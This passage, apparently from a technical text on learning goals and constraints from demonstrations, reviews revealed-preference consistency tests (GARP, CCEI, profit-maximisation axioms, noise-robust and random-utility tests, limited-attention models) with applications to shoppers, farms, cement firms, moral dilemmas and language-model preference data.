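Choi and colleagues also compared the scores with household wealth. Wealth results from many decisions over many years, so they considered it a demanding test of whether the experiment measures a general ability. They used the score of the household member most involved in its finances and controlled for income, education, occupation, age and family structure. Among 517 households, a CCEI one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth. Other versions of the analysis gave figures between 15% and 19%, and the association changed little when they added earlier years' income or replaced current income with a more flexible function of it.

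They concluded that consistency in the experiment reflects an ability that people use in many kinds of decision. This is a reasonable reading of a correlation, but measuring the same person's consistency in two settings would test it more directly. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* did this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. In the experiment, each customer made 22 choices between two accounts, with 11 options per choice. The researchers also had records of every purchase these customers made at the chain over 24 months. They added up each person's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables and treated each month as one choice.

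| The same 1,055 people | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per person | 22 | 24 |
| Average CCEI | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| People with no violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| People who beat their own shuffled choices | 77.1% | 22.7% |

The two averages are almost the same, but the correlation between people's scores in the two settings was close to zero. It was also close to zero when the researchers used the Houtman–Maks index, the money pump index or a fourth measure.

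Noise in the scores could be part of the explanation but is unlikely to be all of it. Among 938 of the chain's customers with four years of records, scores from one pair of years had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.19 with the same person's scores from another pair. In a separate experiment with 302 people, scores for choices about risk, sharing money with a stranger and buying food had correlations of 0.25 to 0.41. If one trait lay behind all these scores and the rest were noise, the correlation between experiment and supermarket should still have been about 0.2, which the researchers would easily have detected with 1,055 people. They suggest that consistency is several skills rather than one.

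The correlations within the experiments may also overstate how far a skill carries over from one task to another. All three tasks used the same kind of screen, and about a quarter of the participants followed a rule that suited it, choosing options near the middle whenever the two prices were similar. Those who did this in the risk task were more than twice as likely as the others to do it when sharing money. Such a rule can produce consistent choices without the person weighing one outcome against another.

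The last row of the table uses a stricter benchmark than uniform random choice. The researchers kept each person's budgets but shuffled the shares of spending among them, so June's split between meat and vegetables might be paired with October's prices. They counted a person as an approximate maximiser if at most 5% of the shuffled versions had a higher CCEI than the real one. More than three quarters of people met this standard in the experiment, but fewer than a quarter did in the supermarket. Most of the shoppers' high scores therefore came more from steady habits than from a systematic response to prices. A shopper could fail this test without being erratic. Someone who spends about half her money on meat every month, with small random variations, will be almost perfectly consistent but will usually fail.

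The supermarket budgets are also partly artificial. To get a price for meat, the researchers averaged the shelf prices of the meat each person bought that month, weighted by quantity. If someone bought better cuts in December, meat looks more expensive that month, even though she could have bought the cheaper cuts. The researchers also tried narrower categories, such as pork alone, and prices averaged over all customers, but still found no correlation with the experiment.

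They then tested whether shoppers' preferences changed with the circumstances. To compare spring with autumn, they calculated each shopper's CCEI for each season separately and for the two together. If her preferences differ between the seasons, the combined score should be lower than both. But larger datasets usually have lower scores anyway, so they repeated the calculation with the same months divided at random. The combined score fell by 0.012 on average for spring and autumn, compared with 0.009 for random divisions. They found similarly small but statistically significant differences between mealtimes and other hours, and between discounted and full-price purchases. The method could be used to study limits as well as goals. For example, a tester with enough demonstrations could compare a driver's trips in rain and on dry roads.

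People also became more consistent with practice. The average CCEI was 0.967 for the first 11 choices in the experiment and 0.981 for the last 11. Frequent shoppers scored higher in the supermarket, but shopping frequency made no clear difference in the experiment. A high score on a quick laboratory exercise would therefore not show that someone drives consistently, so a tester should measure consistency on the task the learner will learn from, after the demonstrators have had time to practise.

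### Farms and firms with known prices

Tests of firms are closer to constraint inference, because the reward is known. In *Farm Level Nonparametric Analysis of Profit Maximization Behavior with Measurement Error*, Zereyesus, Featherstone and Langemeier tested 377 Kansas farms using records from 1988 to 2007. They grouped each farm's activity into two outputs (crops and livestock) and three inputs (labour, capital and purchased supplies). Twenty years of records give 380 WAPM comparisons per farm.

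All 377 farms failed the test, with an average of 191.5 violations in 380 comparisons. The comparisons consist of 190 pairs of years, each compared in both directions. If prices barely change between two years, the more profitable plan earns more at either year's prices, so the pair produces exactly one violation. A farm whose harvests vary much more than relative prices do should therefore have about 190 violations, however well its owner manages it. The counts ranged only from 184 to 207, which suggests that most pairs of years were like this. The result refutes the hypothesis that each farmer chose exactly the best plan under one unchanging technology, but hail or a drought would be enough to refute it, because farmers choose what to plant but don't control the weather.

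The researchers then allowed technology to improve, comparing each year's plan only with plans from earlier years. The average fell to 72.9 violations out of 190 comparisons. Every farm failed again, since even the best had 8 violations. If good and bad years had come in random order, we would expect about 95 violations, and a farm that became more profitable every year would have none. The average farm improved somewhat, while the worst, with 167, must have declined for much of the period. Zereyesus and colleagues needed much less measurement error to explain the data, which they saw as strong support for technological change. But part of that reduction would have happened anyway, because they had dropped half of the conditions. The share of comparisons that failed is a fairer guide, and it fell from 50% to 38%.

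Even allowing for improving technology, the typical farm's records were compatible with profit maximisation only if they contained errors with a standard deviation of about 11% of an average quantity. Zereyesus and colleagues note that when Lim and Shumway tested statewide totals, errors of about 3% were enough for nearly every US state. Adding up thousands of farms cancels out much of the bad luck and bad judgement on each one, so pooled records can come close to passing even when no individual farm's records would.

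The reward may also be flawed. The paper reports that the researchers scaled every price and quantity to average one. If they calculated profits from the scaled figures, the reward would not be a farm's actual profit, because its few sheep would count for as much as its thousand acres of wheat.

A study in New Zealand shows how one missing measurement can affect the result. *Application of the Adjusted Weak Axiom of Profit Maximization* (Dooley, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2017) used 1,785 pairs of records from dairy farms over five years. The test did not require every comparison to hold, only that each year's plan be more profitable at that year's prices than the previous year's plan more often than chance would predict. This was true in two of the years, but in two others and in the data as a whole, the current plans did significantly worse. The cows live mainly on pasture, which grows according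 to the weather and was not recorded. When the grass grew poorly, farmers had to buy feed, which appeared in the data only as higher spending and lower earnings. The researchers could not readily separate the farmers' responses to prices from their responses to the weather.

Chambers and Rehbeck (2024), in *Testing Profit Maximization in the U.S. Cement Industry*, had even more limited data. They knew the industry's total output and its total use of limestone, coal, labour and other inputs for each year from 1993 to 1998, and which firms were operating, but not what any firm produced. Their test uses a linear program to check whether each year's totals can be divided among the firms operating that year so that every firm satisfies WAPM. If they can't, a second program finds the division that minimizes total forgone profit.

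They found no division that worked when they assumed that technology was fixed and no firm made a loss. The industry must have forgone at least \$755.1 million, in 1996 dollars, whatever its technology. When they let technology improve and allowed firms to make losses, the data passed the test. They considered these looser assumptions unrealistic, because cement kilns had changed little in those years and firms that lost money would probably have closed.

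Cement firms can fail WAPM even when they maximise profit, because the test assumes that firms take prices as given. Cement is a concentrated industry, so a large producer can raise the price by selling less. At the observed price, such a firm would seem to earn more by selling more. Chambers and Rehbeck expected the failure for this reason and treated it as confirmation that the industry is not competitive. In constraint inference, this corresponds to testing demonstrations against the wrong reward.

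### Judgements about a war dilemma

Moral limits matter most for value learning, and researchers have applied GARP to moral judgements too. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose the morally right way to resolve a wartime dilemma in which saving some lives meant sacrificing others. According to a report from UC Santa Barbara, the study had more than 1,700 subjects, and the dilemma was comparable to those President Truman faced.

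We can apply GARP by treating surviving civilians and surviving soldiers as two goods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 civilians and 200 soldiers are at risk, and each civilian death saves two soldiers. In a second scenario, 200 civilians and 100 soldiers are at risk, and it takes two civilian deaths to save one soldier. A woman accepts 20 civilian deaths in the first scenario, which leaves 80 civilians and 40 soldiers alive. She accepts 160 in the second, which leaves 40 civilians and 80 soldiers alive. But in the first scenario she could have had 40 civilians and 120 soldiers, which is better than the outcome she chose in the second. In the second she could have had 80 civilians and 60 soldiers, which is better than the outcome she chose in the first. No consistent ranking of outcomes explains both judgements, because each implies that she prefers the outcome she chose there to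 the one she chose in the other scenario.

Guzmán and colleagues found that people's judgements satisfied GARP. Many people chose compromises, sacrificing some lives to save others instead of giving one side complete priority. These answers are more informative because someone who compromises has many opportunities to contradict herself, while someone who never sacrifices a civilian passes the test automatically.

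According to the university's report, Guzmán thinks the best explanation is that the mind constructs and maximises a "rightness function". GARP alone cannot establish this. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* cites a finding by Geoffroy de Clippel and colleagues that people who look like maximisers often follow simple rules with the same effect. The subjects were also judging a story, and might act differently if they had to make the decision themselves.

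Moral judgements can be coherent without following a fixed limit. Suppose one person saves as many soldiers as he can without exceeding 20 civilian deaths, and so accepts 20 deaths in both of the invented scenarios. Another person weighs the lives against each other. She accepts 20 deaths in the first scenario but only 4 in the second, where each death saves fewer soldiers. Both people satisfy GARP. But if a learner assumes that the goal is to save soldiers, no fixed limit on civilian deaths can explain the second person's judgements, because any limit that allows 20 deaths in the first scenario also allows 20 in the second, which would have saved ten soldiers instead of two. A learner that permits everything she has accepted before would set the limit at 20 or more and, in the second scenario, sacrifice at least 16 more civilians than she thinks right.

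### Language models

Language models have done very well on simple versions of these tests and less well on harder ones. In the 2023 study of GPT-3.5, the average CCEI was above 0.997 for all four kinds of budget choice, higher than for human subjects, although Andrews points out that the tasks involved only two goods and relatively few budgets. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gave 39 models 161 rounds each. In every round, a model answered five moral questions at once by choosing from 100 combinations of answers, which limited how it could trade one answer against another. Seven models were more consistent than at least 95% of datasets of random choices from the same menus; about two would be expected to do so well by chance. Most of those models date from 2024, but later work has also found inconsistencies. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found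 widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, though models that used additional reasoning did substantially better. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen, in which telling a model to answer as an economist or a biotechnology expert made it considerably less consistent.

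## Deciding whether noise explains a failed test

Suppose a driver's recordings fail the test for a fixed minimum gap. If the camera misplaced her car by a metre, her driving may have been consistent. If she misjudged the distance on one trip, she was still aiming for a stable limit. But if she felt bolder on some days than on others, there is no single limit for a learner to recover.

A tester who says only that the data are noisy can excuse any failure. To make noise a testable explanation, the tester has to say where the noise came from and how large it could have been.

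### Errors in the recording

Recording error is the easiest kind of noise to estimate, because a tester can measure it separately, for example by filming a parked car at a known distance. Varian's 1985 test uses such a measurement. The tester finds the smallest correction that would make the data pass, then checks whether recording error of the measured size could account for it.

When the reward is known, a quadratic program finds the correction. Let $y^t$ be the recorded choice on occasion $t$ and $z^t$ the corrected one:

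$$R = \min_z \sum_t \lVert z^t - y^t \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad p^t \cdot z^t \ge p^t \cdot z^s \ \text{ for all } s \text{ and } t .$$

If the person chose the best option every time, the true quantities satisfy these conditions and are among the candidates in the search, so $R$ can't exceed the sum of the squared recording errors. If the errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, that sum is $\sigma^2$ times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom for each recorded number. The tester rejects consistency when $R$ is larger than $\sigma^2$ times that variable's 95th percentile.

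For the courier who took (2, 4) on task 1 and (4, 2) on task 2, the smallest correction moves both loads to (3, 3). This changes four numbers by 1 kilo each, so $R$ is 4. The 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom is 9.49, so the tester should reject noise as the explanation if $\sigma$ is below $\sqrt{4/9.49}$, or about 0.65 kilos. Any working scale has a smaller error than that, so recording error doesn't explain her failure.

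If nobody knows $\sigma$, the tester can report this critical value and let readers judge whether the records could be that inaccurate. Zereyesus and colleagues did this for the Kansas farms, but they seem to have used the wrong number of degrees of freedom. They used 380, the number of comparisons between years. But $R$ adds up one squared correction for each recorded quantity, and five quantities over 20 years make 100. With 100 degrees of freedom, the average error needed to explain a farm's record rises from 23% to about 42% of a typical quantity under fixed technology, and from 11% to about 15% when technology can improve.

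### Krishnamurthy's detector

Krishnamurthy gives a test for an unknown goal that measures the correction in money. It adds a slack $T$ to the Afriat inequalities for the recorded purchases $\bar x^t$:

$$U^s - U^t \;\le\; \lambda^t \big( p^t \cdot (\bar x^s - \bar x^t) + T \big) \quad \text{for every pair of occasions } s \text{ and } t .$$

The test has three steps:

1. Find $T^*$, the smallest non-negative slack for which the inequalities have a solution. The product of $\lambda^t$ and $T$ is not linear, but for any fixed $T$ a linear program can check whether a solution exists, so the tester can try a series of values.
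2. Simulate the recording errors $\varepsilon^t$ many times. In each simulation, compute the most by which they could have distorted a comparison, $M = \max_{s \ne t} \, p^t \cdot (\varepsilon^t - \varepsilon^s)$.
3. Reject consistency if $M$ reaches $T^*$ in no more than 5% of the simulations.

If a consistent person's true purchases satisfy the Afriat inequalities, the recorded purchases satisfy them with a slack of $M$, because using the recorded purchases changes each comparison by at most $M$. $T^*$ is therefore at most $M$, so the test wrongly rejects a consistent person no more than 5% of the time. The errors may be correlated with each other, as they would be if a scale always read a little high, but they must be independent of the purchases.

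The shopper who bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) has a $T^*$ of 2 euros, which is equivalent to her CCEI of 0.8 because both her budgets were 10 euros. If the recorded weights have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 kilos, $M$ reaches 2 euros in about 3.5% of simulations, so the test rejects consistency. If the standard deviation is 0.5 kilos, $M$ reaches 2 euros in about 21% of simulations, so recording error remains a possible explanation.

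The true purchases can be inconsistent even when $T^*$ is at most $M$, because errors can hide a violation as well as create one. If the scale had recorded Tuesday's 2 kilos of pears as 4, the shopper's purchases would have passed with no slack. Krishnamurthy's theorem also includes the converse, which rules this out, and that part is wrong. The 5% bound doesn't rely on the converse, but a tester shouldn't read a pass as proof of consistency.

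An earlier paper, *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020), also covers errors in the prices, as when a shopper misreads a label. It shows how to choose prices that make the detector less likely to miss an inconsistent chooser. The tester nudges all the prices in a random direction and in the opposite direction, simulates inconsistent responses to each set of prices, and counts how often the detector accepts them. The tester then moves the prices towards the set that produced fewer misses. This helps only if the simulated responses resemble those of a real inconsistent chooser.

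### When only the average error is known

Both tests require knowing how the errors are distributed, and testers often don't. But if they allow errors of any kind, every dataset will pass. In *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2018) avoid both problems by assuming only that some feature of the errors, such as the error in total spending, averages zero across people.

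Each person has a set of possible errors that would leave her true data consistent. The method tests whether errors chosen from these sets can average zero over the population. Suppose every household's records could be consistent only if it had overstated its spending. The errors then couldn't average zero, and the test would reject consistency. People can have completely different preferences, and the errors don't need to be independent or normally distributed. The method also covers curved budgets and firms that minimise costs.

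Aguiar and Kashaev first applied the test to a Spanish survey that tracked households' spending, to see whether each household planned its spending over time with one unchanging utility function and a constant discount rate. They assumed that households reported their total spending correctly on average, even if they misremembered what they had bought. No one had checked this in Spain, so they relied on Danish and Swedish studies that compared surveys with official records. The test did not reject the model for people living alone, although an exact test on the same households had. It did reject the model for couples, and Aguiar and Kashaev suggested this was because a couple's spending combines two people's preferences. For constraint learning, this is another reason to test demonstrators separately.

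They also re-examined a budget experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which most participants had failed the exact test. They considered two kinds of error:

- If participants had misread the prices on the graph, with errors that averaged zero, the test did not reject utility maximisation.
- If participants' hands had slipped when they clicked, again with errors that averaged zero, it strongly rejected utility maximisation.

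Data from another laboratory give some support for both assumptions about the average. People there clicked on targets on a budget line or tried to find given coordinates on it, and their errors showed no clear bias.

The rejection is the more informative result because it rules out unbiased slips of the hand as a full explanation. Misread prices remain a possible explanation, but the test concerns the whole group, so it doesn't show that any particular participant was consistent. If people did misread the prices, a learner would wrongly compare each choice with the options on the screen instead of the options the participant thought she saw.

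### Slips that are rarer when they cost more

Models of Boltzmann-rational choice, which many constraint learners use, allow for mistakes but make costly ones less likely. From a menu $S$, the person chooses option $x$ with probability

$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{\exp(\beta u(x))}{\sum_{y \in S} \exp(\beta u(y))} .$$

For any finite $\beta$, every possible dataset has a probability above zero, so no dataset can strictly contradict the model. If the tester is free to choose $\beta$, some value will always fit best. Suppose a courier chooses between two loads every day and takes the worse-paid one 20 times in a row. The best fit is $\beta = 0$, which describes her as choosing at random even though she made the same choice every day. A statistical test would still reject that description, because a random chooser would produce this sequence only about once in a million tries.

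If the utilities are also unknown, the model can exactly match the choice frequencies from a single menu by giving more popular options higher utility. To test the model, we need to use it to predict something it was not fitted to.

One method is to fit the model to some choices and use it to predict others. Suppose that when two routes differ by one minute, 38% of drivers take the slower one. This implies a $\beta$ of about 0.5 per minute, so only about 8% should take a route that is five minutes slower. If 25% of 200 drivers do, the model is wrong about how the chance of a mistake depends on the time lost. Perhaps many weren't paying attention, or didn't care about time. The tester should also compare the model's predictions with those of a simple alternative, such as a fixed rate of random choice, because a model can predict better than chance and still be a poor account of people's mistakes.

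The model also implies that the odds between two options don't depend on the other options available, because $P(x \mid S) / P(y \mid S) = \exp(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$. People often violate this when two options are nearly the same. Suppose 200 drivers split evenly between a motorway and a coast road. A second motorway then opens alongside the first, and of another 200 drivers, 50 take each motorway and 100 take the coast road. The odds between the old motorway and the coast road have fallen from 1:1 to 1:2. Chance would produce a change this large only about once in 500 times. Letting $\beta$ differ between the two sets of options wouldn't explain the change, because two routes with equal utility should stay equally popular at any noise level.

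Scobee and Sastry's likelihood relies on the same property. In their model, forbidding some paths leaves the odds between the remaining paths unchanged. Suppose 30 of 100 people cross an empty room along the left wall, 10 along the right wall and 60 through the middle. If a table then blocks the middle, the model predicts that 75 will go left and 25 right. If people split evenly instead, the learner may still locate the table correctly, but its model of how they choose is wrong. A tester can check directly whether the odds stay the same by recording people with and without an obstacle, as Scobee and Sastry did.

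### Making random behaviour the hypothesis to reject

In the tests so far, the tester assumes that the person is consistent and looks for strong evidence against that assumption. Poor data give the test less power, so an inconsistent person is more likely to pass.

In 2023, Laurens Cherchye and colleagues proposed making random behaviour, rather than rationality, the hypothesis to reject. The tester computes a consistency index such as the CCEI for a person's choices, generates many random datasets on the same budgets, and describes her as approximately rational only if her index is higher than the indices of at least 95% of those datasets.

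With this approach, weak data count against the claim of consistency. About eight in nine random shoppers satisfy GARP on the two-day fruit budgets and so have a perfect index. No shopper can score higher than 95% of them, so the test rightly treats two days of data as too little to show consistency.

Seror used a close variant to identify the seven language models that answered moral questions more consistently than random choosers. Two of the seven also passed at the stricter 1% level. The approach suited that study because each menu offered only some of the possible answers and might have left out the one a consistent model would have chosen. An exact test would have counted some of the resulting choices as violations, but the random datasets used the same menus and so had the same problem.

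However, beating random choice is a low standard. A person with two stable moods might do so easily, even though no single goal explains her choices. The reversed test is best used as a first step, to check whether the data contain enough structure to be worth modelling. A tester still needs the other tests to find out whether one goal or one limit explains that structure.

### Preferences that vary

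A random utility model explains inconsistent choices without assuming that anyone makes mistakes. On each occasion, the model draws a ranking from a fixed distribution, and the person chooses the option ranked highest. The distribution may describe one person's moods or a population in which people have different but stable rankings.

McFadden and Richter showed in 1991 how to test this when the tester knows what share of people choose each option from each budget. On the two-day fruit budgets, a shopper violates GARP exactly when both her choices fall in the inner stretches, where one day's budget line lies inside the other day's budget, so a consistent shopper chooses from the inner stretch on at most one day. If everyone is consistent, the shares of people who choose from it on Monday and on Tuesday add up to at most 100%. If the shares are 70% and 50%, no distribution of consistent preferences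 could produce them, even if the tester sampled different shoppers on each day.

With more budgets, the tester divides each budget line into pieces wherever it crosses another, and lists every pattern of pieces that a consistent person could choose. This list can become extremely long. A linear program then searches for weights on the patterns that reproduce the observed shares.

In a sample, the observed shares will differ from the true ones by chance. In *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016), Kitamura and Stoye find the mixture of consistent patterns closest to the observed shares, then use resampling to judge whether chance could account for the remaining distance. Deb, Kitamura and colleagues point out in *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) that McFadden and Richter's test needs large groups of people who face the same prices and spend the same amount, which records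 of everyday purchases never provide. So Kitamura and Stoye first had to estimate what people would have bought at a common level of spending.

Deb and colleagues avoided this step by changing the hypothesis. In their model, people weigh what they buy against the money it leaves them for other things, instead of dividing a fixed budget among the goods in the data. They tested the model on household spending in Canada and the United Kingdom and found support for it. Individuals' preferences could change over time, as long as the distribution of preferences across the population stayed the same.

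That freedom makes the model hard to reject. If shoppers picked a random point on each fruit budget, a third of them would choose from the inner stretch on each day. The two shares would add up to 67%, so even a population choosing at random would pass.

Limits can vary in the same way, and this hypothesis is easier to test when the reward is known. Suppose a courier draws a new limit on total weight every day, for reasons unrelated to her pay. Whatever the rates, she earns most by using the whole limit, so the total weight of her loads should have the same distribution on every task. If the tester assigns tasks at random, comparing these distributions would expose the courier whose limit was 6 kilos on one task and 8 on the other, whom the pairwise comparisons missed.

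### Cycles in pairwise choices

Suppose people judging options two at a time prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60%, and C to A 60%. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if people choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, then they choose A over C at least half the time. The violation doesn't by itself show that people have no consistent rankings.

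But a mixture of consistent rankings can produce these rates. No ranking can place A above B, B above C and C above A all at once, so each ranking agrees with at most two of these three statements. Each ranking also agrees with at least one. The three rates in any mixture therefore sum to at least 1 and at most 2. For three options, a mixture exists whenever the sum lies within these bounds.

At 60% each, the sum is 1.8. One mixture that fits has the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB at about 27% each and the other three rankings at about 7% each. At 70% each, the sum is 2.1, and no mixture fits. The strongest cycle a mixture can produce has rates of 67%, and it comes from three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

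In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter and colleagues used this distinction to challenge decades of claims that people have intransitive preferences. They reconsidered Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment and more than 20 other studies and found that a mixture of consistent rankings could explain the data from many of them.

Models of a single noisy ranking are much more restrictive. If every option has one score and the person adds independent noise to each score before comparing them, the choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, the rate at which A beats C must be at least as high as the larger of those two rates. The Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for two options, also requires the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C.

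| A over B | B over C | A over C | Bradley–Terry | Strong transitivity | Weak transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | Fits | Holds | Holds | Fits |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fits |
| 60% | 60% | 55% | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fits |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

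Rejecting a mixture can take a lot of data. If all three observed rates in a cycle are 70%, the tester needs about 170 judgements of each pair before their sum is significantly above 2 at the 5% level. If the rates are 80%, about ten judgements of each pair are enough.

### Human feedback and language models

These conditions matter for language models because developers train many of them on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method fits a reward model that gives each answer one score. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard version uses the Bradley–Terry model, a useful approximation that often works well.

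*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) objects that one score per answer cannot represent cycles, which it describes as common in feedback from people with differing preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also lists cycles and disagreement between annotators as violations of Bradley–Terry. Both points count against a single ranking, but a cycle in pooled feedback doesn't show that any annotator is inconsistent. To show that, a tester would have to check whether the rates at which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A sum to more than 2, which requires many judgements of each pair. A dataset with only one judgement per pair can't supply these rates.

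Pairwise choices also can't reveal which rankings different groups of annotators hold, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes, citing a result by Qin and colleagues. Suppose half of the annotators rank three answers ABC, from best to worst, and half rank them CBA. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them BCA and half ACB. Yet nobody in the first population ranks B first, while half of the second does. Asking annotators to rank all three answers would distinguish the two populations.

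Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether language models' choices fit a single ranking. In each of four tasks, seven models compared every pair of 50 items, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers ordered the items by average win rate and measured how far each set of three fell short of strong transitivity. They compared the average shortfall with the averages from 1,000 datasets simulated from a model that gives each item one score and can use any increasing function to convert score differences into win rates.

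The test rejected the hypothesis that choices follow a single ranking for nearly every combination of model and task. It rejected it for all 28 combinations when the researchers held the prompt wording and option order fixed, so variation in those doesn't explain the result. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

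But some of these departures are tiny. With prompt and order fixed, the typical excess shortfall ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas. A single noisy ranking describes the Qwen 3.6 city results almost perfectly, even though the test rejects that ranking.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, allowing for purely random answers. They held out all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. This is good evidence that the inconsistencies have some structure, but weaker evidence that mixed rankings cause them, because in eight of the 28 combinations the best mixture had just one ranking, even though the transitivity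 test had rejected a single ranking there too. The researchers also acknowledged that errors shared between comparisons could look like several rankings.

The separate rankings don't have to reflect different values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the most heavily weighted one, which looks like confusion about Denver.

The researchers also fitted a mixture of rankings to human votes on the moral dilemmas. One ranking, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favoured law-abiding people of high status, and a third had the remaining 15%. The votes came from many people, so the mixture may describe disagreement between voters, and it doesn't show that any one voter's ranking changes.

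### Telling slips from changes of mind

We often can't tell from choice frequencies whether people made slips or their preferences varied. The Boltzmann model is a random utility model, which adds fresh noise to the utility of every option on every occasion. Any frequencies that fit it therefore also fit a mixture of rankings in which nobody makes a mistake. If a driver keeps a gap of less than 20 metres on one trip in ten, we can't tell from that rate whether she regretted the short gap or was content with it.

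A tester can learn more by changing how the choices are collected. If a person gives the same answer twice within a minute but often a different one a month later, her preferences have probably drifted, because independent slips would make her answers differ equally often over both intervals. If the tester doubles the pay for every option, Boltzmann slips should become rarer, while a person whose ranking varies may keep varying just as much. The tester can also replay the recording and ask her whether she would do the same again. Her answer also needs interpreting, but if a driver winces at her own tailgating, the learner has a reason to leave that trip out.

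## Testing models of limited attention and other bounded rationality

A person may fail a consistency test without making a mistake or changing her mind, because she follows a procedure simpler than comparing every option. She might, for example, rule some out at a glance and choose the best of the rest. Ruling options out this way works like an internal constraint, and a constraint learner can easily mistake it for an external one. For example, a driver who never notices a faster road behaves the same way as a driver who isn't allowed to use it.

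The commuter who took the bicycle rather than the bus, the bus rather than the taxi, and the taxi rather than the bicycle might be following such a procedure. In the earlier version of this example, a medicine she took on the third day explained her choices. Suppose instead that nothing about her changed between the days, and that on a fourth day, with all three available, she took the bicycle. No single ranking fits these choices, but perhaps she refuses to pay for a taxi when a bus is running, and otherwise likes taxis best, then cycling, then the bus. That rule and ranking produce all four choices.

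### Three ways to narrow a menu

Economists have built several models of this idea. Three of them differ in how the person narrows the menu, but all include ordinary rational choice as a special case.

- In rational shortlisting, which Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed in 2007, the person uses two relations. She drops every option that another available option beats on the first relation, then picks the survivor that no other survivor beats on the second. Either relation can leave pairs unranked or contain a cycle, but two options can't each beat the other.
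- In limited attention, which Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay introduced in 2012, the person has one complete ranking but considers only a part $\Gamma(A)$ of each menu $A$. Removing an option that she was ignoring does not change what she considers: if $x \notin \Gamma(A)$, then $\Gamma(A \setminus \{x\}) = \Gamma(A)$.
- Overwhelming choice, a 2017 model by Lleras and the same three economists, also has one ranking, but a different condition on attention. If the person considers an option in a large menu, she also considers it in every smaller menu that contains it. This suits people who overlook options because there are too many.

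In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) analyzed the commuter's four choices, using letters instead of vehicles. They found that 12 versions of shortlisting, 11 of limited attention and 6 of overwhelming choice explain the choices. The table shows one version of each model and the options it leaves for her final comparison.

| Available | Choice | Shortlisting | Limited attention | Overwhelming choice |
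|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, bus | Bicycle | Both | Both | Bicycle |
| Bus, taxi | Bus | Bus | Both | Both |
| Bicycle, taxi | Taxi | Both | Taxi | Both |
| All three | Bicycle | Bicycle, bus | Bicycle, bus | Bicycle |
| Final ranking, best first | | Taxi, bicycle, bus | Bicycle, bus, taxi | Bus, taxi, bicycle |

The bicycle is her favourite in one explanation and her least favourite in another. Within each model, though, we can work out what all the versions share:

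- Under limited attention, taking the bus away from the full menu changes her choice from the bicycle to the taxi. She must therefore have been considering the bus, so she prefers the bicycle to it. The 11 versions agree on no other comparison.
- Under overwhelming choice, she considered the bicycle when all three were available, so she also considered it when the only alternative was a taxi. She took the taxi, so she prefers taxis to cycling. The 6 versions agree on nothing else.
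- Under shortlisting, the taxi beats the bicycle when there is no bus, so something must remove the taxi from the full menu, and only the bus can. All 12 versions contain her rule about taxis and buses.

The good fit of the two attention models is no evidence for them here, because with three options they fit any choices. For limited attention, we can assume that she ranks the option she took from the full menu highest, and that she considers everything on the full menu but only the option she takes from each pair. These assumptions meet the model's condition whatever she chose. A similar construction works for overwhelming choice, with the option she took from the full menu ranked last.

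Under shortlisting, a demonstrator who chooses an option in each of its pairwise comparisons must also choose it from the full menu, because nothing can remove it in the first step and it beats every survivor in the second. This rules out 12 of the 24 possible sets of choices from three options, while rational choice rules out 18.

### What the models explain in human choices

With four options there are about 630 million combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention, too many to check one by one for every person. Akgün and Gerasimou used constraint programming instead. The tester lists the unknowns, their possible values and the conditions they must meet, and a solver deduces as much as it can. For example, because the commuter took the bicycle from the full menu, neither of the other options can beat it in the first step of shortlisting, which excludes many relations at once. When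 the solver can deduce nothing more, it tries a value, works out the consequences and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction. If no version fits exactly, it looks for the fewest choices the tester would have to drop, as in the Houtman–Maks index.

They also discarded explanations that depart from rational choice more than they need to. For the attention models, they discarded a version if, in another version with the same ranking, the person considers at least as much on every menu and more on at least one. This leaves 3 of the commuter's 11 versions of limited attention and 3 of her 6 versions of overwhelming choice.

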